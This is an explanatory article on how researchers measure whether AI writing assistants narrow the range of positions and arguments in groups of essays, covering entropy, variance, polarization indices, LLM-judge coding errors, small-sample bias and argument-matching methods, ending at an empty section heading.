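# Measuring whether AI writing assistants narrow the range of views a group of writers expresses

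## What it means for a group of writers to lose variety of views

In research on AI writing assistants, homogenization means that a group of writers' texts differ less from one another than those of a stated comparison group. Studies usually compare writers who had an AI assistant available ("assisted") with writers who did not ("unassisted"). Most current assistants run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Because many people now write with a few similar models, researchers have asked whether essays on a disputed question will together cover fewer sides and give fewer reasons, even if each essay is good.

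No single essay can show homogenization. Suppose ten pupils are asked whether schools should ban phones during the school day, and all ten argue clearly for a ban on the ground that phones distract from lessons. Each essay may deserve a good mark, and a teacher who had read only one could not tell that the other nine made the same argument. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) argues that an evaluation that looks only at quality cannot detect homogenization even in principle.

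Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, define an essay's homogenization score as its average similarity to all the other essays on the same topic, so a lone essay has no score. The essays must share a topic because an essay about phones and an essay about taxes will differ whatever their writers think. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, likewise treat diversity as a property of a set of responses to the same prompt. Ten near-identical essays are little evidence by themselves that a group has lost variety, because the question may have favored one answer and ten unassisted pupils might have agreed just as much. The definition of lost variety therefore needs a comparison group.

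### Average and spread

An assistant can change a group's average opinion, its spread (how much the texts differ from one another), or both. Suppose a reader scores each of ten essays from 0 (firmly against a phone ban) to 10 (firmly for it). The last column below gives a simple measure of spread, the average distance of the ten scores from their average.

| Group of ten | Placements | Average | Average distance from it |
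|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Shifted | 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Narrowed | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Shifted and narrowed | 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 6 | 0.4 |

In the shifted group, the number of essays in favour of a ban rises from two to six. That is a concern about persuasion, but the ten writers disagree with one another exactly as much as before. The narrowed group has the same average as the unassisted group, so a study that compared only averages would report no effect, even though both essays in favour of a ban and the two most firmly opposed are gone. An assistant that drew every writer towards one point away from the group's old average would produce something like the last row.

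Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, observe that research on generative AI has mostly examined how well models perform on average and given much less attention to how much their output varies.

A shift in the average can also reduce the spread because the scale has ends. If each unassisted essay is pushed up by five points, the top four all land on 10, the top of the scale. The average becomes 8.8, and the average distance from it falls from 1.2 to 1.04, even though no writer moved towards another's view. A fall in spread near the end of a scale may therefore be just a by-product of a strong push in one direction.

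### Positions, arguments and wording

Placing a text on a scale records only its position, which is the side it takes or its degree of agreement. An argument is a claim or reason the text gives for that position, and a viewpoint is the position together with its arguments. Two essays can both support a school phone ban without sharing an argument. One might argue that phones distract pupils and waste lesson time, and the other that group chats let bullies follow their victims through the school day.

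A group's positions and arguments can narrow independently. Suppose ten writers each write an essay about banning phones in schools, five for and five against, and each gives a different main reason. If they used an assistant and all five supporters wrote about distraction while all five opponents wrote about parents needing to reach their children, the number of main arguments would fall from ten to two. A measure of positions would not detect this change, because the split would still be five to five. Positions can also narrow while arguments stay varied, as when all ten writers come to favour the ban but still give ten unrelated reasons.

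Writers can also vary in their wording, which is separate from variety in their views. Tevet and Berant give the example of someone who turns up late and asks, "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One of their sets of five replies, which includes "Not much" and "It was pretty dull", uses different words in each reply to say much the same thing. Essays can do this too. They can also keep their separate arguments while an assistant gives them all the same phrases. The group then loses variety of style, which may be a pity, but keeps its variety of views.

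Variety of wording and variety of argument are not fully independent, because ten writers cannot make ten different arguments in the same words. When a group loses arguments, its wording will therefore usually change too. But a change in wording alone is poor evidence that the arguments have changed, since ten writers can put one argument in ten ways.

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) lists claims, themes, examples, narrative elements and phrasing as ways in which essays may grow alike. "Diversity" can refer to any of these, and Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that the word has no useful meaning until someone says which differences count. For variety of views, the differences that count are those in positions and arguments. Wording matters mainly because some measures pick it up even when the researcher doesn't want them to.

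### How researchers compare many texts

People can find the positions and arguments in essays by reading them carefully, but this is slow. Comparing every essay with every other adds much more work, since ten essays make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Most studies use software for at least part of this work.

One tool for measuring variety is the embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that a model assigns to a text so that texts similar in content or wording lie close together. The closer together a group's essays lie, the less varied they are by this measure. Xie and Xie compare each essay's embedding with all the others using cosine similarity, which is based on the angle between them. The method takes little effort and needs no list of arguments drawn up in advance. But an embedding mixes topic, position, argument and wording together. Two essays that discuss distraction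 at length, one to support a ban and the other to dismiss it, can end up close to each other, and a group whose essays have moved closer together may have lost arguments or only turns of phrase.

The other common tool is the LLM judge, a language model that labels texts according to a researcher's written instructions. The instructions might ask which side an essay takes or what arguments it makes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a different problem, using a model to sort about a million messages into categories of use defined in a prompt, without any person reading the messages. These labels are easier to interpret than distances between points, but they include the judge's mistakes. If the judge merges two arguments that a careful reader would keep apart, the group looks narrower than it is. Researchers can guard against this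 by comparing a sample of the labels with human ones.

### What a writing assistant does

The models behind the assistants usually go through two stages of training, which Chatterji and colleagues describe for ChatGPT. In pre-training, a model learns only to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it receives. Given the question about phones, it might continue with a second exam question or an angry reply from an internet forum. In post-training, developers train the model to produce responses that count as good. A feedback-tuned model is one whose post-training used human ratings of its answers. It will normally answer the question about phones, in a way that raters have tended to reward.

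When a model is tuned on human feedback, people generally rate its answers one at a time or choose the better of two. These ratings do not by themselves reward the model for giving different good answers to different people. Earlier work had suggested that tuning on feedback makes a model's output less varied, so Padmakumar and He included both a base model and a feedback-tuned one in their study.

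Xie and Xie point to another cause in how products draw words from a model. Many use a setting called temperature (τ), which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose, to simplify, that a model chooses among three ways of opening the case for a ban, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Of a thousand people who asked, roughly 658 would get the most common opening instead of 500. The group's openings would be less varied, even though each person received a likely one.

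Assistants use such models to continue a writer's text, draft whole passages or revise finished ones. On the platform that Padmakumar and He used, writers could press the tab key to see five possible continuations, then accept and edit one or reject them all. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had models write an opinion paragraph from only a rating of agreement between 0 and 100, or from a few bullet points. They also had models improve or rewrite a paragraph that the writer had already finished.

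In everyday life, people seem to use assistants more often to work on existing text than to create new text. Chatterji and colleagues report that about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT are to modify the user's own text, for example by editing, critiquing or translating it. Some assistants only comment. The tool in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) places praise, criticism and questions beside a draft. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) describes systems that lay out a range of ideas for the writer to explore.

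### Two routes to narrowing

The more direct route is insertion: the assistant puts similar text into many essays. How much this narrows a group should depend on how much each writer supplies, and a standard formula that Xie and Xie use makes the reason plain. Let Y be a draft's placement on the 0–10 scale and c the request that a writer sends to the model. Then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | c]) + E[Var(Y | c)]

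where Var is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and E is an average. The total variance of the drafts is the variance between requests, meaning how far the model's average draft changes from one request to another, plus the variance within requests, meaning how much drafts differ when the request is the same.

The ten unassisted essays in the table have a variance of 2.0. Suppose the model's drafts for any one request have a variance of 0.4. If all ten writers type the same question and give no opinion, the variance between requests is zero and the total is 0.4, the same as in the narrowed group. If each writer instead states an opinion, and the model's average draft lands halfway between that opinion and the group's average of 4, the variance between requests is 0.5 and the total is 0.9, still less than half the unassisted variance. These numbers are invented, but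 they illustrate why having the model draft from a request with little detail looks riskier than having it lightly revise a finished paragraph.

An assistant can also reduce the variety of views less directly, by influencing which ideas writers develop. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen. A suggestion appears before the writer has finished working out what to say, so the writer stops searching for ideas and starts judging the suggested one. That idea then shapes what the writer develops, though the writer still feels fully in control. A pupil who had meant to write about sleep might see a suggestion about bullying, reject the sentence, and write a paragraph about bullying anyway. If nine other pupils see similar suggestions, all ten essays could end up making the same argument in different words.

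Researchers need different methods to detect the two routes. Padmakumar and He's platform recorded every keystroke, so they could separate the model's text from what the writer typed. Such a record shows which text was inserted, but the paragraph on bullying would appear in it as entirely the pupil's own. To detect the assistant's influence there, a researcher would have to compare what assisted writers typed themselves with what unassisted writers produced, or trace which suggestions each writer saw.

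Neither kind of evidence establishes what the writers believe. A writer may accept a suggested sentence because it is fluent and the task is nearly over, and hold the same opinion afterwards. Another may sincerely take up a suggested topic without changing their position. Texts show what writers were willing to present as their own, but researchers who want to measure beliefs have to ask the writers separately.

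### Why a loss of variety might matter

In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, a 2026 opinion paper in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani argue that groups think well partly because their members think differently. They quote John Stuart Mill, who held that knowing a subject required "hearing what can be said about it by persons of every variety of opinion". They also fear a feedback loop in which people absorb the common patterns in a model's output and write accordingly, and developers then train the next model on that writing. The paper relies on other people's studies, so it offers a reason to look for narrowing but should not itself count as evidence that assistants have narrowed anyone's views.

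*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) summarizes a related theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan. When many decision-makers converge on one algorithm, they can make worse decisions collectively even if the algorithm is the more accurate choice for each of them. The result applies to essays only by analogy, since an essay is not a decision, but what is best for each writer may likewise not be best for the set of essays.

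However, Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that variety makes coordination and communication harder, and that some standardization may help. Some arguments are also bad. Suppose three of ten essays relied on a false statistic, and an assistant led their writers to replace it with reasons that other essays already gave. The number of distinct arguments would fall, but readers would be better off. Counting arguments therefore can't establish whether a fall in spread is a loss, because that depends on which arguments disappeared.

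## Measuring the spread of positions

To measure how widely a group's positions spread, researchers first code each essay by recording the position it takes. Coding errors can look just like a change in the writers' positions.

### Coding essays by position

Human coders read each essay and label it according to written instructions. Two coders usually label some of the same essays, because their disagreements show how much the instructions leave to judgment. A trained classifier is a model that learns from texts people have labeled and then labels new ones. An LLM judge is quicker to set up because it needs no labeled texts to learn from.

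People or language models can sort essays into a few categories by position or rate them on a scale. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had GPT-4o label essays on whether money leads to happiness as for, against or neutral. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, used five categories for essays on two-sided public debates. One LLM judge wrote a short statement of each side, and another labeled every essay as strong support, weak support, neutral, weak opposition or strong opposition. Röttger and colleagues had about ten people rate the stance of each paragraph from 0 to 100, without knowing who had written it or that AI might have been involved. The team later trained a model to predict these ratings, but used it to choose among AI drafts rather than to measure spread.

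Finer coding keeps more information. With three categories, a writer who moves from "ban phones outright" to "a ban is probably worth trying" is still coded as "for", so the data don't show the change. With only two categories, neutral essays must be coded as "for" or "against". *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments* (Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima, 2021) reports the criticism that forced two-way choices make people look more divided than they are. But finer distinctions are harder to draw reliably, since two careful readers may agree that an essay supports a ban and still disagree about whether the support is strong.

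### Entropy and the effective number

Suppose that 100 unassisted writers discuss a school phone ban, and that 45 are for it, 35 against and 20 neutral. Shannon entropy turns these shares into one number:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the share of essays in category k and the sum runs over all the categories that occur. Here the sum is 0.45 × 1.152 + 0.35 × 1.515 + 0.20 × 2.322, or about 1.51. The unit is the bit. Roughly speaking, 1.51 is the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it would take to find out the position of an essay picked at random. If all the essays took one position there would be nothing to ask, and the entropy would be zero. With three categories it can't exceed log₂ 3, or about 1.585, which it reaches when each has a third of the essays.

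Entropies in bits are awkward to compare because they are not proportional to diversity. In *Entropy and diversity* (2006), Lou Jost gives an example from ecology. A community of sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse, in the ordinary sense, as a community of eight, but their entropies are 4 bits and 3 bits. A 25% fall in entropy here corresponds to a 50% fall in diversity. Jost therefore recommends converting entropy into an effective number, the number of equally common categories that would give the same entropy. For an entropy of H bits, the effective number is 2^H. For the unassisted writers it is 2^1.51, or about 2.85, so their positions are almost as varied as three equally common positions.

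Other effective numbers give rare categories more or less weight. Counting the positions that occur gives 3 for this group, while 1/Σp_k², which gives common positions more weight, comes to 2.74. The choice matters more in a lopsided group. If 50 writers were for, 49 against and one neutral, the count would still be 3, but the effective number from entropy would be 2.10. Jost prefers the version from entropy because it weighs each category exactly by its frequency.

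Now suppose that 100 assisted writers split into 33 for, 33 against and 34 neutral. Their entropy is about 1.58 bits and their effective number is 3.00. Both are higher than for the unassisted writers, so the assisted writers' positions are more varied by this measure. Yet 34 assisted writers declined to take a side, compared with 20 unassisted writers, which many people would consider a loss of disagreement.

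### Taking the order of positions into account

The entropy rises because the formula treats the positions as unordered, like species or colors, even though neutral lies between for and against. A group split evenly between for and against has an entropy of 1 bit. A group split evenly between for and neutral has the same entropy, though its members disagree much less.

Using more categories doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 40 writers are strongly for a ban, 40 are strongly against and 20 are neutral, and an assistant softens every strong position into a weak one. The entropy on the five-category scale is 1.52 bits both before and after. If the positions are scored from −2 to +2, however, their variance falls from 3.2 to 0.8.

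In the three-category example, researchers can score "for" as +1, neutral as 0 and "against" as −1. The unassisted writers then have a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.79 (0.80 − 0.10²), while the assisted writers have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.66. Variance falls even though entropy rises, because writers who move from the ends to the middle bring the scores closer together. The table adds two simpler groups and a measure of agreement that the next paragraphs explain.

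| Against / neutral / for (%) | Entropy (bits) | Effective number | Variance | Agreement A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 / 20 / 45 (unassisted) | 1.51 | 2.85 | 0.79 | −0.20 |
| 33 / 34 / 33 (assisted) | 1.58 | 3.00 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| 50 / 0 / 50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0 / 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Variance has its own weakness, because it treats equal gaps between scores as equal differences in opinion. On a five-point scale, someone who is neutral and someone who strongly agrees are as far apart as someone who disagrees and someone who agrees, although only the second pair are on opposite sides. Koudenburg and colleagues illustrate this with two distributions. In the first, 40% strongly disagree, 11% disagree, 28% are neutral, 19% agree and 2% strongly agree. In the second, the shares are 7%, 38%, 8%, 37% and 10%, so nearly everyone is in one of two opposed camps. The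 researchers expect people to see the second distribution as more polarized, but its variance is lower, at 1.43 against 1.52.

The political scientist Cees van der Eijk proposed a measure of agreement, A, that needs only the order of the categories. It is 1 when everyone chooses the same category, 0 when all categories are equally common, and −1 when half the group is at each end. The calculation, explained in the documentation of a statistics package on R-Forge, cuts the distribution into horizontal layers. In the unassisted group, the bottom layer holds 20 writers from each position, 60 in all, and has an agreement of 0. The next layer holds the 15 remaining opponents and 15 supporters, and has an agreement of −1. The last 10 supporters form a layer with an agreement of 1. Weighting each layer by its share of the writers gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1, or −0.20. For the assisted group,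 A is 0.01, so both A and variance indicate less disagreement with assistance. *What polarizes citizens?* applied A to 817 survey questions in Germany.

Some researchers look instead for two peaks in the distribution, which statisticians call bimodality. Sarle's bimodality coefficient is

BC = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

where skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is and kurtosis how heavy its tails are. A flat distribution on a continuous scale has a value of about 0.55, and researchers take higher values as a sign of two or more peaks. When Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Polarization*, tried the coefficient on artificial data, it often classed lopsided distributions with a single peak as strongly bimodal. A group in which most writers favor one side and a dwindling number the other could therefore look polarized. The coefficient also suits three categories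 badly. For the assisted writers it is 0.66, well above the usual threshold, although their most common position is neutral.

Di Martino and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, the distance from unimodality, which is the largest rise in frequency moving outward from the most common category. Among the unassisted writers, the share rises from 20% neutral to 35% against, which gives 0.15. The assisted writers have a value of 0 because the shares only fall on either side of neutral. This measure does not depend on how far apart the peaks are, so it would not detect two camps moving closer together if a gap remained between them.

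There is no agreed index for measuring the spread of positions. Koudenburg and colleagues had about 60 researchers rate how polarized 15 distributions of opinion were, then built an index that weights each pair of opinions by the distance between them and by whether they fall on the same side of neutral. The index matched the ratings better than the standard deviation or van der Eijk's measure did, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the team had fitted the weights to those ratings. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) has since proposed another index and tested it against the same expert ratings.

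### Narrowing and depolarizing

A group's positions narrow when its members concentrate on fewer of them, and depolarize when opposing camps shrink or move closer together. A move from 45/35/20 to 33/33/34 depolarizes the group without narrowing it, since all three positions remain and are more evenly represented. A group can also narrow while becoming more divided. If the 34 neutral writers had to pick a side and split evenly, the group would lose a position and the effective number would fall from 3 to 2, while the variance would rise from 0.66 to 1.

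Variance can fall even as opinions form sharper camps. Suppose four writers hold positions at 0, 4, 6 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the two on each side of the middle meet halfway, the writers end up at 2, 2, 8 and 8. The variance falls from 13 to 9 and the entropy from 2 bits to 1, but four separate opinions have become two tight camps. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) rejects variance as a measure of polarization because of cases like this. Part of the difficulty is that "polarization" has several meanings. *SimPol* (2026) recounts that an earlier review distinguished nine, including the dispersion of opinions and agreement within each camp, which increases as people on the same side become more alike.

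Variance and entropy measure different aspects of spread, so a study of homogenization that reports only one can mislead. An assistant that made everyone neutral would lower both, but one that made only some committed writers neutral might lower variance and raise entropy. Whether that counts as a loss of variety depends on whether the reader cares more about how many positions appear or how far apart they are. The full set of shares is the most useful result to publish, since readers can calculate any of these measures from it.

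### What coding mistakes do to the spread

Suppose that every essay in a group supports the ban, but the coder mislabels 10% of them, half as "against" and half as "neutral". The recorded shares are then 90%, 5% and 5%. These errors raise the entropy from zero to about 0.57 bits and the effective number from 1 to about 1.48.

The same mistakes don't change the measured entropy of a group that is truly divided into equal thirds, because each category gains as many essays as it loses. If unassisted writers were evenly divided and assisted writers unanimous, entropy would truly fall by 1.58 bits, but a study using this coder would measure a fall of about 1.02 bits. Mistakes that are spread evenly over the wrong labels and equally common in both groups therefore tend to make narrowing look smaller than it is.

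Ratings on a scale behave similarly. If readers' errors are unrelated to the true positions, the variance of the errors adds to the variance of the positions. Suppose the true standard deviation is 20 points among unassisted writers and 10 among assisted ones, and a single reader's error has a standard deviation of 15. The measured standard deviations would be 25 and 18, so the spread would appear to fall by only 28% when it had actually halved. Averaging ten independent readers per text, roughly as many as Röttger and colleagues had, would bring the figures to about 20.6 and 11.1, a fall of 46%.

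Errors that differ between groups are more dangerous, because they can make an effect appear where there is none. Assisted prose may concede points to the other side and qualify its claims even when it reaches a definite conclusion, and a judge might mistake this for neutrality. Suppose assisted and unassisted writers both divide 45% for, 35% against and 20% neutral. The judge codes the unassisted essays correctly but marks a fifth of the assisted essays on each side as neutral. The assisted writers are then recorded as 36% for, 28% against and 36% neutral. Their entropy appears to rise from 1.51 to 1.58 bits, and their variance to fall from 0.79 to 0.63. Although the two groups' positions are divided identically, this is about the same as the supposed effect of assistance in the earlier example.

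This worry applies to real results. Kim and colleagues found that models hedge their supporting arguments more than people do. Abdulhai and colleagues used an LLM judge and found more neutral essays among heavy users of an assistant, whereas human readers in Röttger and colleagues' study thought AI-assisted writers were more extreme. Differences in coding could explain this disagreement, but so could differences in the topics, the models and how people used the assistant.

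The obvious check is to have people code a random sample from each group, without knowing which essays had assistance, and to tabulate their labels against the judge's for each group separately. The table should show which labels the judge confuses, because overall agreement can hide a bias. Two judges may both be right 90% of the time while one scatters its errors and the other turns every doubtful essay into a neutral one. Agreement can also be high for uninteresting reasons. If 90% of essays are "for", a judge that gives that label to everything will agree with a perfect coder 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, corrects for this:

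κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For that judge, both kinds of agreement are 90%, so kappa is zero.

Researchers can also test a judge directly by taking unassisted essays with a clear position, adding qualifications and smoother phrasing without changing the conclusion, and seeing whether the labels change. They can compare the labels with the writers' own ratings of their agreement, which Röttger and colleagues collected. If the labels are more neutral with AI assistance but the ratings are not, the judge may have misread the essays, or the essays may fail to take the writer's side. The ratings alone can't show which is true, so someone still has to read the essays.

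If the error rates are known, researchers can correct the shares. In the example, the judge keeps only 80% of the assisted essays on each side, so dividing 36% and 28% by 0.8 recovers the true 45% and 35%. But if researchers wrongly estimated that the judge keeps 90%, they would get 40% and 31%. Estimates from small samples can easily be this far off. Kim and colleagues report 70% agreement between one author and their judge, but this comes from 20 essays and is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 85%.

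### Why small groups look too uniform

Even if every label is correct, entropy measured in a small sample will also be too low on average. Suppose half of a large population is for the ban and half against, so that the true entropy is 1 bit, and a researcher samples two writers. Half the time the two will agree, giving an entropy of 0, and half the time they will disagree, giving an entropy of 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, half the true value.

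Statisticians call an estimate that puts the sample's shares straight into the entropy formula a plug-in estimate. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, explain why it is too low on average. The sample's shares are right on average, but entropy is a concave function (its graph curves downward), and the average of a concave function over varying shares is lower than its value at the average shares. An old remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds an estimate of the shortfall. In bits it is

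H_corrected = H + (K − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where K is the number of categories, N is the number of essays and ln 2 is about 0.693. Papers that use natural logarithms leave out the ln 2. With three positions the correction adds 0.14 bits for 10 essays, 0.036 for 40 and 0.004 for 400. If a study compared 40 assisted writers with 400 unassisted ones from the same population, the assisted group would on average appear about 0.03 bits less varied merely because it was smaller. That is nearly half the gap of 0.07 bits between the two groups in the main example.

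Sources differ on what to use for K. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) counts only the categories that appear in the sample, while *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes the correction for cases where the full number of categories is known and finite. Position codes are such a case because the researcher fixes them in advance. However, using the full number can overcorrect if a position has no supporters in the population. If everyone in the population supports the ban, the positions of a sample of ten writers will have an entropy of exactly zero, which is correct, but the formula will raise it to 0.14.

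The correction also does not make a small sample precise. With 45 writers from a population divided 45/35/20, the usual large-sample formula gives the entropy estimate a standard deviation of about 0.065 bits, twice the bias of 0.032. Variance estimates are also too low in small samples, by a factor of (N − 1)/N, but dividing the sum of squared distances by N − 1 instead of N removes that bias completely.

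No estimator of entropy is free of bias in general, as McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA*. They compared seven estimators with their own on simulated samples of 10 items, with between 2 and 50 categories. When there were more categories than items, the estimators with the least bias tended to vary most from sample to sample. The choice of estimator can also change the size of the effect a study reports. Arora and colleagues repeated a study that used the difference between two entropies to measure how strongly a noun's grammatical gender is associated with the adjectives used with it. In Italian, a better estimator reduced the measured association from 20.0% of its maximum to 11.4%.

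With three or five positions, a sample of a few dozen essays will usually include all the common ones, and the simple correction is adequate. The correction works much less well when there may be more categories than essays, as can easily happen when researchers count arguments, because some categories must then be missing from the sample and nobody knows how many.

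## Counting the different arguments a group makes

Researchers can list positions before reading any essays, but they can't anticipate every argument a group of writers might make. So they extract the arguments from each essay, decide which ones are the same, and count how many different ones remain.

### Extracting the arguments

Studies now tend to use a language model to list the arguments in each text. Kim and colleagues had a model state each essay's main argument in one sentence and then list its sub-arguments, the distinct claims that support the main one. An essay usually had four or five sub-arguments. Padmakumar and He asked a model to summarize each essay into "simple and distinct bullet points" and got about seven key points per essay. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, studied the range of information in language models' answers and divided the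 text much more finely. They had a model go through each answer three sentences at a time and list every relevant claim, which produced about 40 claims per answer.

The count depends on the size of the unit, meaning how much of a text is treated as one argument. A pupil might write that phones disrupt lessons because notifications arrive at any moment and the class then takes minutes to settle. That could be one argument, a claim with two reasons, or three claims. If ten pupils mention disruption but explain it in different ways, they share one argument when the units are large and make many when the units are small. Counts from studies with different units are therefore not comparable.

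Small units are also expensive because they create far more pairs to compare. Kim and colleagues needed 294,765 comparisons for the sub-arguments in just 30 debates, which cost about $300.

An extractor can also distort an argument or leave it out, and fixing one problem may worsen the other. Wright and colleagues tried three prompts. The one they chose produced the most accurate claims, rated 4.69 out of 5 on average, but missed about 0.25 relevant claims per passage. Another prompt missed only 0.06 but was rated 4.58. They preferred accuracy because they planned to discard some claims at random anyway. In a study of narrowing, omissions would do more harm if the extractor tended to miss unusual arguments, since those are most likely to distinguish one writer from another.

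### Deciding which arguments are the same

The simplest way to match arguments is to compare their words. Rouge-L, one of the two similarity measures that Padmakumar and He used, finds the longest series of words that two sentences share in the same order. In its common form, the score is twice the length of that series divided by the total number of words in both sentences. "Phones distract pupils from their lessons" and "Pupils learn less when phones are around" make much the same point, but the longest series they share is one word, so they score 2/13, or 0.15. "Phones do not distract pupils from their lessons" contradicts the first sentence but scores 12/14, or 0.86, against it. Their other measure, BertScore, compares embeddings of the words, so it can match some paraphrases.

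Padmakumar and He used agglomerative clustering to turn similarities into a count. It starts with every key point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is one minus the similarity of their least similar members. Merging stops at a threshold the researcher chooses, and each remaining cluster counts as one key point.

The share of key points that count as different depends largely on the threshold. With Rouge-L, the share for unassisted writers was 98.2% at a threshold of 0.5, 94.1% at 0.6, 79.2% at 0.7 and 54.3% at 0.8. The last threshold is very loose, since two ten-word sentences can merge if they share three words in order. The gap between unassisted writers and those who used a feedback-tuned model was only three to six percentage points, but it had the same direction at every threshold. With BertScore, however, essays written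 with a base model were slightly less varied than unassisted essays at three thresholds and slightly more varied at the fourth, so a result that appears at only one threshold is weak evidence.

Wright and colleagues used a stricter test based on meaning. Two claims match only if a model trained to recognize implication classifies each as implying the other. "Phones distract pupils" and "Phones distract pupils and lower their grades" would not match, because the first doesn't imply the second. The test avoids merging claims that only share vocabulary, but it counts partly overlapping claims as entirely different.

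Kim and colleagues instead had an LLM judge read pairs of arguments from the same debate and choose one of four labels:

- *Equivalent* arguments make the same essential claim in different words.
- *Strong overlap* means that they share a core claim but at least one adds something.
- *Weak overlap* means that they point in the same direction but make different central claims.
- *Different* arguments share nothing of substance beyond the question.

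The study's main results treat the first two labels as a match. This choice matters about as much as the choice of a distance threshold. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of human sub-arguments had no match under this rule, but 94.9% had none when only equivalent arguments counted as matches. For essays that models wrote from the question alone, the figures were 9.1% and 60.6%. The gap between people and models is similar under both rules, at 32 and 34 percentage points. But human sub-arguments were 4.5 times as likely as model sub-arguments to be unmatched under the looser rule, and only 1.6 times as likely under the stricter one.

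The judge's instructions also determine what counts as a main argument. They require the label "different" whenever two essays take opposite sides, so a count of main arguments is partly a count of positions. They are less clear about two essays that support a phone ban for different reasons, because the shared core proposal suggests strong overlap while the different reasons suggest weak overlap. If the judge chose strong overlap, ten essays that each give a different reason for a ban could count as repetitions of one main argument. Counting sub-arguments comes closer to measuring reasons, because the judge has separate instructions to compare supporting points even when the essays disagree.

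Even reliable labels may not sort arguments into neat groups. For example, one argument for a ban might be that phones distract pupils, a second that they distract pupils and help bullies, and a third that they help bullies. The second overlaps with the first and third, but those two don't overlap with each other. Kim and colleagues found that when one sub-argument matched a second and the second matched a third, the first and third matched only 64% of the time. A method that groups all arguments linked by a chain of matches would count one argument in the phone example, while the clustering rule that Padmakumar and He used would count two. Wright and colleagues add a claim to a cluster if it matches any one member, so chains can form, and they then run a second procedure to break up large clusters.

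### The share of different arguments and the unique rate

"Unique" has two meanings in this research. Padmakumar and He report the share of unique key points, which is the number of clusters divided by the number of key points. Kim and colleagues call an argument unique only if no other argument in the group matches it. If five pupils give one argument each and only the two about distraction match, the group has four different arguments, so the first measure is 4/5, or 0.8. Three arguments have no match, so the second measure is 3/5, or 0.6.

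The second measure also depends on how many arguments the researcher examines, because a larger group gives each argument more chances to meet a match. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate the unique rate for a random sample of fixed size m:

U_m(G) = (1/|G|) Σ_i C(|G| − 1 − d_i, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1)

where |G| is the number of arguments in the group, d_i is the number of others that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a (zero if b is larger than a). Each term in the sum is the probability that argument i meets none of its matches when the researcher draws it together with m − 1 others.

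For the five pupils and a sample of three, each unmatched argument contributes 1. Each distraction argument contributes C(3, 2)/C(4, 2), or 0.5, because half of the possible pairs drawn alongside it exclude the other distraction argument. The unique rate is then (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/5, or 0.8. A sample of all five always includes both distraction arguments, so they contribute nothing and the rate falls to 0.6, even though the essays are the same. For main arguments, Kim and colleagues set the sample size m to five, or to the number of human writers if there were fewer.

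Ignoring group size can produce a large false effect. Suppose ten arguments are equally common in a population and each writer gives one at random. On average, 66% of writers in a group of five will give an argument no one else in the group gives, compared with only 14% in a group of 20. The number of different arguments per essay also falls, from 0.82 to 0.44. A study comparing five unassisted writers with 20 assisted ones could therefore report a large drop in variety even if the assistant had no influence.

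Researchers who compare equal samples still have to choose the sample size, which can determine which group looks more varied. The table shows three groups of ten essays, where each essay makes one argument. The last column gives the effective number of arguments, calculated from entropy in the same way as the effective number of positions.

| Essays making each argument | Different arguments | Unique rate, m = 10 | Unique rate, m = 5 | Effective number |
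|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.56 | 5.0 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3.4 |
| 5, 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 2.0 |

With all ten essays, the group dominated by one argument has the highest unique rate, because it has four arguments that nobody repeats. With samples of five, the evenly divided group in the first row has the highest rate. The full-size unique rate is zero for both the first and last groups, although the first makes five arguments and the last makes two. Publishing the number of essays that make each argument would let readers calculate all of these figures.

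### Rarefaction and accumulation curves

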